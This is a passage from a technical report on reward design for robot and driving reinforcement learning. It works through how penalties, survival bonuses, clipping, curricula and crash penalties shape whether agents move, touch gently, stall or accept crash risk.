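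The team then multiplied the action penalty by ten. They trained agents three times at each of the penalty weights 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The weighted-sum agents no longer achieved high task rewards, but agents trained with the new method still did.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a run earns a task reward of 800 and a penalty of 5,000, about the scale that Abdolmaleki and colleagues report. With a penalty weight of 0.05, its score is

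0.95 × 800 − 0.05 × 5,000 = 510

After the tenfold increase, the same run scores 760 − 2,500 = −1,740. A humanoid that sends no commands to its motors scores at least 0, so barely moving now earns a higher score.

As with the distance term in the CARLA reward, an engineer who knew about the change could adjust the weight to match, in this case by dividing it by ten, so the test is not evidence that a weighted sum can't express the right preference.

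On a task where a humanoid had to copy recorded human movements, the weighted sum had a larger hypervolume than the new method. The authors still preferred their own policies on that task because the robot's feet jittered less.

### Pain and gentle touch

Robot hands have to make contact to do anything useful, so a penalty for force can't simply discourage contact. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalised sudden increases in force, which they called "pain". If the force on a fingertip rises by m newtons between one step and the next, the reward is

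pain = −m × (1 − a(m)), where a(m) = 1/(1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

The function a(m) measures how acceptable an impact is. It is close to 1 for a light touch and close to 0 for a hard one, so the penalty grows slowly at first and then quickly:

| Increase in force in one step | Pain |
|---|---|
| 1 N | −0.12 |
| 2 N | −1.0 |
| 3 N | −2.6 |
| 5 N | −5.0 |

The task was to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force using a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motors. The hand received 20 commands a second. Success added 1 to the reward and ended the episode. An agent that goes from no contact to 5 newtons in one step incurs a penalty of 5, for a total reward of 1 − 5 = −4. An agent that adds one newton per step takes a quarter of a second and incurs a penalty of about 0.6, for a total of about 0.4. An agent that never touches the block gets 0.

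Agents trained on the task reward alone learned quickly and hit the block hard. Their reward had no term for impact, so they weren't trading one term for another. When Huang and colleagues added a pain penalty, the agents avoided all contact, even though pressing gradually would have earned a higher return. They had encountered the penalty before they discovered the reward for success. Large penalties can cause agents to become inactive in this way.

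The team kept the pain penalty rather than lowering its weight, and added a reward for curiosity about pain. A separate model predicted how much pain an action would cause, and the agent received a bonus when the prediction was wrong, as long as the pain was small. Agents with this bonus learned as quickly as those with no penalty, and pressed the block gently. Rewarding curiosity about the hand's movement in general worked much less well, because the agents explored unusual hand positions and rarely touched anything.

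A second version of the task used a "fragile" block that broke if the force rose by more than 3 newtons in one step. Breaking it subtracted 0.5 from the reward and ended the episode, while success added 5. Agents trained only on these two outcomes broke the block a few times and then stopped touching it. The large reward for success didn't help, because the agents had no graded signal favoring a softer touch. Adding pain and curiosity about pain to the reward solved this problem too.

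The results also held on a real Shadow Hand, with three training runs per condition. However, the task was only a single press on a foam block, and the real hand trained for 25,000 steps, compared with 500,000 in simulation.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues used the same pain term for two simulated tasks, touching a block and turning a dial to a target angle. They varied the weight on pain from 0 to 0.9 and put the remaining weight on the task reward. Agents trained on the weighted sum tended to learn early either to complete the touching task or to avoid pain, but not both.

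| Task | Weighted sum | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Touching, midway through training | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Touching, after training | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Turning, after training | 14.4 | 15.4 |

These figures are hypervolumes. An agent that completed the task immediately and without pain would get a perfect score of 20. By the end of training, the weighted sum had almost caught up on the touching task. It remained further behind on the turning task, where the hand has to stay in contact with the dial while moving it.

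### Joint limits, scraped calves and hard footfalls

Papers on walking robots from 2026 give more recent examples, though most are only remarks in descriptions of reward design. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a Unitree Go1 in simulation and ran the policy on the real robot. In earlier attempts, the robot's joints had hit their position limits for a single time step, which would be easy to miss in a video but can damage a real joint.

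The researchers added a penalty with a weight of −100 for each joint at its limit. Perfect tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate earns 10 per step, so one joint at its limit for one step cancels ten steps of perfect tracking, or 0.2 seconds of walking. The paper doesn't give an earlier weight for this term. The old reward may have weighted joint limits too lightly or left them out.

The robot's lower legs had also scraped along the ground when it walked backwards, so Dowdy and Chagas Vaz added penalties of −1 for contact with a calf and −10 for contact with a thigh, which they say improved stability. To make the feet land more softly, they penalised the square of the force on each foot with a weight of −0.00002. A force of 100 newtons subtracts 0.2 from the reward, while 500 newtons subtracts 5, which cancels the reward for tracking the commanded speed perfectly.

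They also penalized changes in the policy's output and departures from the normal joint positions more heavily than other researchers did. The larger penalties improved performance at higher speeds, so a smoother policy isn't necessarily worse at the task. They published no before-and-after measurements for any of these terms, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

In *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained a simulated Unitree B1 that swung its legs for too long when moving slowly. They think it was probably collecting the reward for time in the air, which had a weight of 5. Under the printed formula, keeping one foot up for an extra 0.1 seconds adds 0.5 to the reward. The torque penalty has a weight of −0.0005, so cancelling that gain would take 1,000 newton-metres of torque. Air time is a shaping reward, so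 the longer swings had no value of their own. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz noticed the long swings by watching the simulation and reported no fix.

Sleiman, Hammoud and colleagues (2026) write in *HLO-AMP* that humanoids trained with hand-shaped rewards commonly end up stomping with flat feet and crouching with bent knees, though they offer this as a general observation and don't count cases. To avoid this, they trained a Unitree G1 to imitate recordings of a person walking, lifting a box and carrying it. The robot then walked quietly, from heel to toe, with nearly straight knees. They compared its smoothness with that of other controllers that had also learned from human recordings, so the comparison doesn't show how much less smooth the robot would have been with a hand-shaped reward.

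Imitation didn't protect the motors from a heavy load. While the real G1 carried a box of about 7 kg, three joints exceeded their effort limits during an 11-second period of heavy strain. The robot completed two of three attempts with that box. With 8 kg it failed all three, and the runs ended when the motors overheated or the researchers stopped them. The reward did include penalties for exceeding limits, but the load was close to the most the robot could physically carry, and changing the reward weights could not have reduced it.

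Some foot-force penalties also stop increasing at high forces. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) penalises the combined vertical force on a humanoid's feet above 500 newtons, but counts at most 400 newtons of the excess, so the penalty stops growing at 900 newtons. Such a cap can keep rare large impacts from dominating training, but it removes the incentive to soften the hardest ones.

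### Why there are fewer cases for robot arms

There are few well-documented cases of slamming or excessive force by robot arms and hands. Many papers include a penalty on force, but the designers may have added it as a precaution rather than because an earlier policy pressed too hard.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a UR5e arm to push a wooden block to a target. The basic reward was −1 at every step until the block arrived. In simulation, some policies shoved the block hard enough to slide the rest of the way, and others rolled it. The basic reward penalised neither behaviour because it had no term for force or steady contact.

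Lin and colleagues added a penalty of 0.2 for each step in which the force reached 50 newtons, and a reward of 0.2 for each step in which the fingers touched the block. They report far fewer shoves and rolls, and higher success rates in simulation and on the real arm, where a collision counted as a failure. They ran 20 simulated and 10 real trials per condition.

The new terms still permit some rough handling. Getting the block to the target one step sooner adds 1 to the reward, enough to offset the penalty for five steps of excessive force. A force of 500 newtons also has the same penalty as one of 50. On the real arm, Lin and colleagues supplemented the reward by limiting the gripper's speed and stopping the arm if the torque in a joint became too high.

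Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained policies for a real Sawyer arm to insert a peg into a hole while keeping the forces on its wrist low. They tried two weighted sums of these objectives, with 5 and 20 per cent of the weight on force. Both policies concentrated on a single objective early in training. A policy trained with their new method improved on both objectives from the start, and did as well on each as the weighted-sum policy that favoured that objective. They trained only one policy for each setting, so chance may explain part of the difference.

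Sometimes a robot finds a rough solution because it never learns the careful one. Sleiman and colleagues trained a single policy to move a box without human recordings to imitate. It succeeded in only 3.6 per cent of simulated episodes, and in those it kicked the box along the ground to the target. The policy usually reached the box but never learned to grasp it with both hands. A larger penalty for kicking would probably have eliminated the few successes without teaching it to lift the box.

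Newer rewards for manipulation often specify how much force to use instead of only penalising it. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) gives a robot hand a commanded grip strength and rewards it for matching the corresponding contact force, so squeezing too hard or too softly lowers the reward. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) subtracts 0.02 for each newton of difference from a desired force and another 0.02 for each newton above a safety threshold, so each additional newton above the threshold lowers the reward by 0.04. This penalty keeps growing as the force increases, unlike the penalty for the UR5e.

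A controller can also limit force without relying on the reward. In *Models Matter* (2026), real robots learned to insert parts into one another. Some methods damaged the parts during learning, and the damage was worst when a method could scale up its force commands, because failed insertions then led to violent contact. A method that used impedance control, which makes an arm yield under contact somewhat like a spring, caused no comparable damage because the controller limited the contact force no matter what the robot had learned.

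## Standing still and ending early when penalties outweigh the task

A robot can also give up its task to avoid penalties. Bohez and colleagues' Minitaur did this when it stood still under the heaviest power penalty, as did the robot hands that avoided all contact. Sometimes inactivity is the best policy under the reward as written. In other cases, skilled movement would earn more, but the agent settles on doing nothing before it learns the skill. If the reward is negative at every step, a robot can raise its return by falling over, because the fall ends the episode.

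### What a motionless robot earns

Take the Unitree reward again, with a weight of 1.5 on velocity tracking and σ = 0.5. If the command is 1 m/s and the robot stands still, its error is 1 m/s and it receives

1.5 × exp(−1²/0.5²) ≈ 0.03 per step

Perfect tracking earns 1.5, about 1.47 more than standing still, so walking earns more overall only if it adds less than that in penalties. At lower speeds the margin is much smaller.

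| Commanded speed | Tracking reward for standing still | Most that perfect walking can add in penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 1.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.03 | 1.47 |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.00 | 1.50 |

Other quadruped rewards use the same kernel with larger weights. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) uses a tracking weight of 2.0, which gives a margin of 1.96 at 1 m/s, and *MPC-Injection* (2026) uses 4.0, which gives a margin of 3.93 at the same speed.

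These margins assume perfect walking, which a robot can't do early in training. A robot that shuffles forward at 0.2 m/s under a 1 m/s command receives 0.12, only 0.09 more than it gets for standing. If shuffling adds more than 0.09 in penalties, the return goes down. Learning algorithms mostly try small variations on the current policy, so the first changes towards walking can lower the return even when good walking would earn 1.47 more than standing.

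An untrained policy also incurs far larger penalties than a skilled one. The joint-acceleration penalty is 0.03 when the speed of each of the twelve joints changes by 2 radians per second within a step. The penalty grows with the square of the change, so changes of 14 radians per second make it 49 times as large, or 1.47, which equals the whole advantage of walking at 1 m/s.

### Walking robots that stayed in place

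Engineers ran into this problem with some of the first learned controllers for real four-legged robots. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) weakened every cost except the task objective at the start of training, because the ANYmal robot otherwise tended to stand still early on. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) reported that a Unitree A1 trained with the full penalties from the beginning learned to stay in place because of the penalties on joint movement.

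Kumar and colleagues didn't use a tracking kernel for the A1, so a kernel's flat tail can't explain the robot's behaviour. Their forward term was 20 times the speed, up to 0.35 m/s, so every extra 0.1 m/s added 2 to the reward, up to a maximum of 7. An untrained robot could still reduce its total reward by moving, because one penalty is 0.02 times the squared change in the forces on the feet between one time step and the next. Assuming the forces are in newtons, a foot that takes up a quarter of the 12 kg robot's weight within a single time step of 0.01 seconds incurs a penalty of about 17. Loading the same foot evenly over five time steps reduces the total penalty to about 3.5, but the robot has to move before it can learn to do this.

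The fullest account concerns Solo12, a light open-source quadruped. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) found that the agent could ignore the velocity command and stand still, because this keeps several penalties low at once. Their tracking term is exp(−e²), a kernel twice as wide as the Unitree one, so a robot that stands still under a 1 m/s command earns 37 per cent of the maximum. Averaged over all the forward, sideways and turning commands used in training, it would earn about 32 per cent.

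A wide kernel also has an advantage, because the first 0.2 m/s of movement raises that 37 per cent to 53 per cent. A very narrow kernel gives almost no reward for standing still, but it also gives an untrained policy little incentive to start moving. *Around the World* (2026), for example, uses exp(−e²/0.005) for a quadruped weighing 270 grams. With a command of 0.2 m/s, standing still earns 0.03 per cent of the maximum, and moving at 0.05 m/s earns only about 1 per cent.

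Aractingi and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by a common factor:

r = r_vel − k_c · r_pen

Here r_vel is the tracking reward and r_pen is the weighted sum of the penalties. A penalty curriculum raises the factor k_c from 0 to 1 during training, so the robot first learns to follow commands in any manner and then refines its gait.

In a comparison with three training runs per condition, agents trained without the penalty curriculum kept their penalties low but followed the commanded velocity poorly, and their results varied more from run to run. They also ended with a lower average reward than agents trained with the curriculum, although both groups faced the full penalties by then. By the test for stalled learning, the optimiser was at fault, because it had stopped at a local optimum, a policy that small changes don't improve. Starting on rough ground instead of flat ground had a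 similar effect, even with the curriculum.

### A robot that stood instead of jumping

The problem is harder in jumping because half a jump earns very little reward. In *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping*, Atanassov, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a Unitree Go1 to jump to a chosen spot. The robot received the main rewards, for jumping, height and landing position, once per episode. Before take-off it could collect smaller rewards at every step for squatting at the right height, holding its orientation and keeping its joints near their normal position, and it kept collecting them if it never jumped. The team also added a small reward for keeping the feet on the ground early in the episode, because the robot stomped rapidly while squatting.

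One team taught a robot to jump in stages, starting with jumps on the spot, and began many episodes with the robot already in the air and moving upwards. This let it earn rewards for height before it had learned to take off. Without these starting states, the agent failed to learn even the jump on the spot. When the team kept the starting states but went straight to forward jumps, the agent soon settled into standing still, even with 3,000 extra training iterations, yet its total reward was fairly high. The complete method produced a 90 cm jump on the real robot.

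Their reward also multiplied the task reward by a penalty factor, instead of subtracting penalties, to prevent agents from standing still. Some agents stood still anyway, so this was not enough by itself.

### Cars that barely moved

For some driving rewards, standing still is optimal. In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) compared their driving reward with 14 others in the CARLA simulator. Two of the baselines used only a collision penalty as their reward, so the highest possible return was zero. A car can earn that by driving without a collision. If nothing hits a parked car, staying parked also earns zero, so any risk of a crash makes driving the worse choice.

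The two agents averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered 5 and 15 metres per episode, and never completed a route without a collision. Wasif and colleagues took only the reward from the earlier work and used it in their own architecture, with three random seeds, so the result doesn't show how the original system drove.

Low speed alone doesn't identify the cause, since five other baselines also averaged below 1.3 km/h. One of them, ASAP-RL, was rewarded for progress and overtaking, which suggests that the problem was its training or a poor match with the new architecture. A more informative comparison is between two versions of LORD, a method that scores camera-like views of the scene with a vision-language model. The basic version penalises undesirable states without rewarding desirable ones, and its car averaged 0.17 km/h. A version with a speed term averaged 18.9 km/h and succeeded on 67 per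 cent of routes, but it also had the highest average collision speed of all the methods compared, 2.8 km/h.

The car with the lowest collision speed, 0.003 km/h, averaged 0.20 km/h and completed 2 per cent of its routes. Ranking the agents by collision speed alone would therefore put a car that barely moved in first place. The same problem causes the dispute over how far designers can raise collision penalties before a car stops driving.

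### Ending the episode as an escape

If the total reward at each step is negative, ending early saves the agent from further losses. Suppose a clumsy robot loses 1 per step. Over 1,000 steps it loses 1,000, but if a fall ends the episode after 50 steps, it loses only 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is smaller, about 100 against 40, but the robot still loses less by falling.

Standing still can also have a negative total reward. With the Unitree weights, a robot that needs 5 newton-metres at each of its twelve joints to hold itself up incurs a torque penalty of 0.06, twice its tracking reward under a 1 m/s command. The turning-rate term normally keeps the total positive, since a motionless robot receives the full 0.75 when the command includes no turn. If the command also asks for a turn of 1 radian per second, that term falls to 0.01 and the total is about −0.02 per step.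 Falling and ending the episode then scores slightly better than standing still, because a finished episode adds no further penalties.

A robot may be able to end an episode with a small movement. Kumar and colleagues ended an episode when the A1's body pitched by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, or dropped below 0.28 m. Neither they nor the other studies here describe a robot that learned to tip over to avoid penalties. The evidence for the problem comes mostly from the reward arithmetic and from the terms designers add to prevent it.

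The most direct countermeasure is a penalty for failure. With a one-off penalty F and a discount factor γ, the agent still does better by ending the episode if it expects to lose more than F(1 − γ) per step by continuing. At γ = 0.99, Sabatini and colleagues' penalty of 200 for the H1 humanoid therefore discourages ending early as long as the average loss is below 2 per step. Hwangbo and colleagues used a penalty of 1, which at the same γ would be enough only for average losses below 0.01 per step. Whether that is sufficient depends on the size of the other penalties.

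### Survival bonuses

Designers can instead add a constant to the reward at every step so that the total stays positive. For this reason, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024), in *SoloParkour*, gave the robot Solo12 a survival bonus of 0.5 per step when training it to climb, leap and crawl. Their method treats each violation of a limit, such as excessive torque, as a chance of losing all future rewards. If those rewards were negative, the robot would gain by breaking the limits.

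He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, also included such a bonus in the reward for their recovery policy. They trained one policy to run a Go1 quickly past obstacles and the recovery policy to take over when a collision seemed likely.

| Robot | Survival bonus per step | Reward for perfect velocity tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 270 g quadruped, *Around the World* | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Unitree B1, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz | 0.75 | 7.0 |
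| Solo12, Chane-Sane and colleagues | 0.5 | 1.0 at a command of 1 m/s |
| Unitree Go1 recovery policy, He and colleagues | 5 | 10 |

A survival bonus favours whichever behaviour lasts longer, which for an agent early in training is often standing still. If two behaviours last equally long, the bonus doesn't affect which one scores higher.

Suppose standing is perfectly safe and earns only the bonus b. Trying to walk earns g more per step, but the robot falls with probability h at each step. With discount factor γ, the two are worth

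- standing: b/(1 − γ)
- walking: (b + g)/(1 − γ(1 − h))

With a bonus of b = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and a beginner that falls on average once in 100 steps, standing is worth 50, and walking beats it only if g is above 0.495. Under Chane-Sane and colleagues' progress reward, the robot would have to move at about 0.5 m/s to make up for its falls. A bonus of 0.1 would lower the required speed to 0.1 m/s, and with no bonus any progress would make walking better than standing. The bonus stops a robot from falling to escape penalties, but it also means the robot loses more reward when it falls while practising walking.

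The effect shrinks as the robot becomes steadier. Chane-Sane and colleagues' robot climbed a 40 cm step, one and a half times its own height, so the bonus didn't rule out risky movements.

### Clipping the total at zero

Chane-Sane and colleagues also replaced any negative total reward for a step with zero, a practice they took from Rudin and colleagues. Since no step can then reduce the return, the robot never gains by falling early to end the episode.

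Setting negative reward totals to 0 keeps the agent from distinguishing bad steps from worse ones, since a total of −0.1 then gives the same reward as −10. An agent early in training that reduces its penalties from 10 to 5 may see no change in its reward, so it loses guidance when it needs it most.

Clipping can also favour short bursts of rough behaviour. With the Unitree weights, a robot that follows its command perfectly earns 2.25 per step before penalties. Compare two ways of incurring 4.5 in penalties over two steps:

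- Spread evenly, the penalties reduce both steps to 0, for a total of 0.
- Concentrated in one step, they reduce that step to −2.25, which clipping raises to 0. The other step keeps its 2.25.

Both patterns total 0 without clipping, but with clipping the single violent step earns 2.25 more, even though one sudden jolt may strain a real joint more than two moderate ones.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

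Atanassov and colleagues kept the reward positive in a smoother way. They collected the positive terms in r⁺ and the penalties in r⁻, and used

r = r⁺ · exp(−‖r⁻‖²/σ)

Penalties scale the task reward down towards zero but never below it. With σ = 1 and the earlier 1 m/s command, perfect walking earns 1.5 and standing earns 0.03. Walking now beats standing as long as its penalties stay below 2, compared with 1.47 when penalties are subtracted. The robot can be clumsier than before, but standing still earns more once penalties exceed 2, which fits the jumping results.

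Here too, increasing an already large penalty has almost no further effect. Raising the penalty from 2 to 3 lowers the factor from 0.018 to 0.0001, which removes less than 2 per cent of the task reward. Small penalties also have little effect because the curve is flat near zero, so a penalty of 0.1 removes only 1 per cent.

When a penalty multiplies the tracking reward instead of being subtracted from it, its size depends on how well the robot is tracking. *MPC-Injection* uses an otherwise additive reward but puts twice the squared vertical velocity inside the tracking kernel, which amounts to multiplying the tracking reward by a factor that shrinks as the robot bounces faster. A robot that tracks perfectly loses about 0.8 per step by bouncing at 0.17 m/s. One that bounces on the spot under a 1 m/s command loses only 0.015 through this term, so the term hardly discourages pointless movement.

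Wasif and colleagues multiply four scores between 0 and 1, for speed, lane position, heading and stability. If any score is zero, the product is zero, so a car earns nothing from it by standing still in the centre of its lane. For the same reason, a car with a lane score of zero gains nothing from it by correcting its speed. When Wasif and colleagues removed the whole product, their car slowed from 19.4 to 0.58 km/h. This removed both the speed score and the multiplication, so the experiment doesn't show which had kept the car moving.

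### Raising the penalties gradually

A penalty curriculum reduces the penalties early in training without changing the final reward. When the penalty multiplier k_c is 0.1, an untrained policy with penalties of 3 per step loses only 0.3, so it has a chance to learn to walk. Kumar and colleagues likewise began with very small penalties and raised them on a fixed schedule.

*GeCCo* (2025) trains legged robots to place their feet on specified contact points and adjusts the penalties according to performance. Penalties start at zero and grow with the robot's level. The robot moves up a level after completing at least ten stages in an episode and down after completing fewer than five. If heavier penalties discourage movement so much that the robot can't finish five stages, the penalties shrink again. This protects against inactivity, but a robot that keeps performing poorly may never train under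 the full penalties.

A curriculum can't help if inactivity is still the best policy once the penalties reach full strength. Aractingi and colleagues varied the weight on power loss and tested the resulting policies at 1.5 m/s in simulation.

| Weight on power | Power | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 W | 0.079 m/s |
| 1 | 13.7 W | 0.092 m/s |
| 4 | 10.2 W | 0.145 m/s |
| 10 | 7.7 W | 0.198 m/s |
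| 20 | 5.5 W | 0.275 m/s |

The robot's tracking accuracy fell gradually, but because the kernel is wide, the tracking reward fell by only about 7 per cent from the first row to the last. Aractingi and colleagues write that training fails above a weight of 10, although the robot was evidently still moving at well over 1 m/s under the policy in the last row.

If the schedule raises the penalties too quickly, the robot may stop before it has learned to walk well, while a slow rise means it spends longer practising a rough gait that it must later unlearn. The training curve also becomes harder to read, because the reward can fall as k_c rises even while the robot's movement improves.

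### Penalising the stall itself

He and colleagues penalised inactivity directly. Their running policy loses 20 at each step in which the robot is static, more than 2 metres from its goal and facing the wrong way. They describe this as a penalty for wasting time and don't report that an earlier robot froze. Some hesitation would be unsurprising given the other weights, because the penalty for a collision is 100, while running at 3.1 m/s, the robot's top speed in their tests, earns 6.9 per step. One collision therefore cancels the reward from about 14 steps at full speed.

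A robot can avoid the stall penalty by turning roughly towards the goal and standing still, because the penalty applies only when the robot faces "the wrong way", at least 105 degrees from the direction of the goal. Only the rewards for speed and for reaching the goal then favour moving.

Time limits can discourage stalling without a separate reward term. The robots in *GeCCo* have 8 seconds to reach the next stage before the episode ends. Sleiman and colleagues end an episode if their humanoid takes too long to pick up the box, and they also give it a constant bonus for staying alive. The bonus matters because a time limit deters stalling only if the robot has future reward to lose. If the total reward at each remaining step would be negative, the robot can also avoid those steps by waiting for the limit. In Wasif and colleagues' simulations, an episode ended after a car had spent 90 seconds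 below 1 km/h. This rule did not deter the two agents with only a collision penalty from parking, because a parked car had no reward to lose.

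## How much crash risk driving rewards accept

Collision-only rewards kept cars parked, but many published driving rewards penalize crashes too lightly. The collision penalty is so small relative to the reward for progress that a car can crash repeatedly and still score higher than one that never moves.

Knox and colleagues measured how much crash risk these rewards allow. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they got the missing details by writing to the papers' authors. The analysis first appeared in 2021, and the journal version followed in 2023.

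### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car, so a sound reward function should give it the higher return.

Knox and colleagues could score both trips under only nine of the ten rewards, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. The team didn't calculate returns for the other nine papers in the survey, but expected a similar proportion to fail.

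In CIRL, a driving method from 2018, the reward at every 0.1-second step includes the car's speed in kilometres per hour. Hitting another vehicle subtracts 100, which driving at 60 km/h offsets in less than 0.2 seconds. In the original CARLA reward, as the survey scores it, totally wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002, while each metre of progress adds 1.

A planner that Wang and colleagues published in 2020 failed mainly because its reward penalizes parking so heavily. The car loses reward for every second it spends away from its desired speed, so a parked car keeps losing reward until time runs out. A crash subtracts only 50, so even crashing at the start would score better than parking.

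Two rewards passed. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections, and LeTS-Drive (2019) steered one through crowds of pedestrians.

| Reward | Successful trip | Crash halfway | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | 36,000 | 16,900 | 0 |
| CARLA | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 550 | 175 | −3,711 |
| Isele and colleagues | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 |
| LeTS-Drive | −31 | −2,342 | −120 |

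For these returns, Knox and colleagues assumed good driving up to the crash and, where a paper gave too little information, a route of 1 km. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would often make the crash penalty count for even less relative to the reward for progress, because the penalty comes later. With CIRL's discount factor of 0.9 per step, the penalty for a crash three seconds away shrinks to 4 per cent of its full value.

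One of the seven failures comes from a racing video game, which nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.

### The indifference point

The two rewards that passed give a trip that is certain to end in a crash a lower return than staying parked. But a real trip only carries some chance of a crash, and the test doesn't show how large that chance can be before parking scores better. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated each reward's indifference point, the chance of a successful trip at which setting off scores the same as staying parked.

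Suppose the car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Its average return is

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Setting this equal to G(parked) and rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

The left side is the number of successful trips per crash. On the right, the numerator is how much worse a crash is than parking, and the denominator is how much better a success is than parking.

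A successful trip covers the full route length d and a crash covers half of it, so the distance driven per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + ½) × d

For the intersection task, the ratio is 9.1/1.8, or about five successes for each crash. The route is about 20 metres long, so a car scores more by driving than by parking as long as it crashes less than once every 0.11 km.

LeTS-Drive is stricter. Its ratio is about 25, and with a route of 40 metres the break-even distance is 1.02 km per crash. (The survey's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The full formula gives −2,342 and reproduces the published indifference point.)

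For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated crash rates for American drivers, which were highest among 16- and 17-year-olds. Drivers over the legal alcohol limit have about 37 times the usual risk, so the team multiplied the teenagers' rate by 37 to represent a drunk teenager, who would crash roughly once every 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score as well as a parked car.

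The comparison is rough because the human figures count crashes reported to the police, while LeTS-Drive's penalty applies to any collision with a pedestrian or fixed obstacle. LeTS-Drive's average speed was also close to walking pace. Still, unreported minor collisions would have to be extremely common to account for a 2,000-fold difference.

The break-even distance also depends on the return for parking. In LeTS-Drive, a parked car loses 0.1 per step until a limit of 120 seconds. If the limit were 240 seconds, parking would score −240 and the break-even distance would fall from 1.02 to 0.42 km per crash, even with the same collision penalty.

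### Converting a penalty into kilometres per crash

The calculation becomes much simpler if parking scores 0 and the reward for progress builds up evenly along the route. Let a successful trip of d kilometres score R, and let a crash halfway score R/2 − C, where C is the crash penalty. The number of successes per crash at the indifference point is then

(C − R/2)/R = C/R − ½

Adding the half trip that ends in the crash cancels the −½, which leaves

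kilometres per crash = C ÷ (R/d)

The break-even distance is therefore the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. With R = 100 and d = 1 km:

| Crash penalty C | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 km |
| 1,000 | 10 km |
| 200,000 | 2,000 km |

With C = 100, for example, a car that completes one trip and crashes halfway through two others earns 100 − 50 − 50 = 0, after driving 2 km and crashing twice. To require even the drunk teenager's level of safety, the designer would have to make one crash cancel the reward from 2,000 successful trips.

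A designer could also choose the crash penalty by expressing the whole reward in money, including outcomes such as injuries, as Knox and colleagues suggest. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure that converts small changes in the risk of death into money. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 and the only cost is the risk of death, driving is worth the same as staying parked when there is one death every 11.6 million km.

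### Would a realistic penalty keep the car parked?

The obvious objection to such a penalty is that an agent trained with it would never learn to drive. If a beginner crashes every 200 metres, a reward of 100 per kilometre and a penalty of 1,000 per crash mean that it gains 100 and loses 5,000 for each kilometre it drives. Staying parked scores better and is the right choice for an agent that isn't yet safe enough to drive, but the agent might then never gather the experience it needs to improve.

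Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and propose two ways around it. Training can start with a policy that already drives well enough, or with a small collision penalty that rises to its true weight as the car improves. For the beginner above, driving is worthwhile as long as the penalty is below 20. Once the car travels 10 km between crashes, the penalty can rise to almost 1,000 and driving is still worthwhile.

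They also point out that a penalty low enough for a beginner is too lenient for a better driver, so no single low value is right throughout training. In their view, the reward describes the task, which doesn't change as the agent improves. Lowering the penalty only temporarily fits this view, since the agent finishes training with the reward the designer wants.

The schedule is a penalty curriculum, like those that got walking robots moving. Knox and colleagues left testing it on cars to future research. It may be harder to use on cars than on the robots, whose penalties applied at every step. A car that crashes once every 2,000 km makes about 2,000 one-kilometre trips without a crash for each one that ends in a penalty of 200,000. Such rare, large penalties make it hard for a learning algorithm to tell whether a small change in the policy helped.

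Much larger simulations have made this less of an obstacle than it was in 2021. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes training on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. At one crash every 2,000 km, that distance would still include 800,000 crashes.

Other designers have limited the crash penalty so that driving never scores worse than parking, however often the car crashes. In *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a collision in CARLA subtracts 20 or half the reward earned so far in the episode, whichever is smaller, so a crash can never push the total below zero. A car that has earned 10 loses 5, and one that has earned 500 loses 20.

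### The same calculation for newer rewards

Low penalties are still common. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives the car 100 points for completing a route, spread evenly over its length. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the trip. Jaeger and colleagues write that the penalty must be small enough that, early in training, the agent isn't punished for starting to drive, which is also the concern in the objection above. Their CARLA test routes are 1 to 2 km long, so the break-even distance is 10 to 20 metres per crash. A car that crashes halfway scores 49 points, compared with 0 for a car that stays parked.

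The reward that Sisask and colleagues used in Tartu gives 0.25 points per waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. At 50 km/h, that is one waypoint every 69 metres, or 3.6 points per kilometre. A crash at the same speed subtracts 2.4 points under the largest collision weight. Without the small terms for comfort and lane position, a car that crashes once every 0.66 km would score the same as a parked car.

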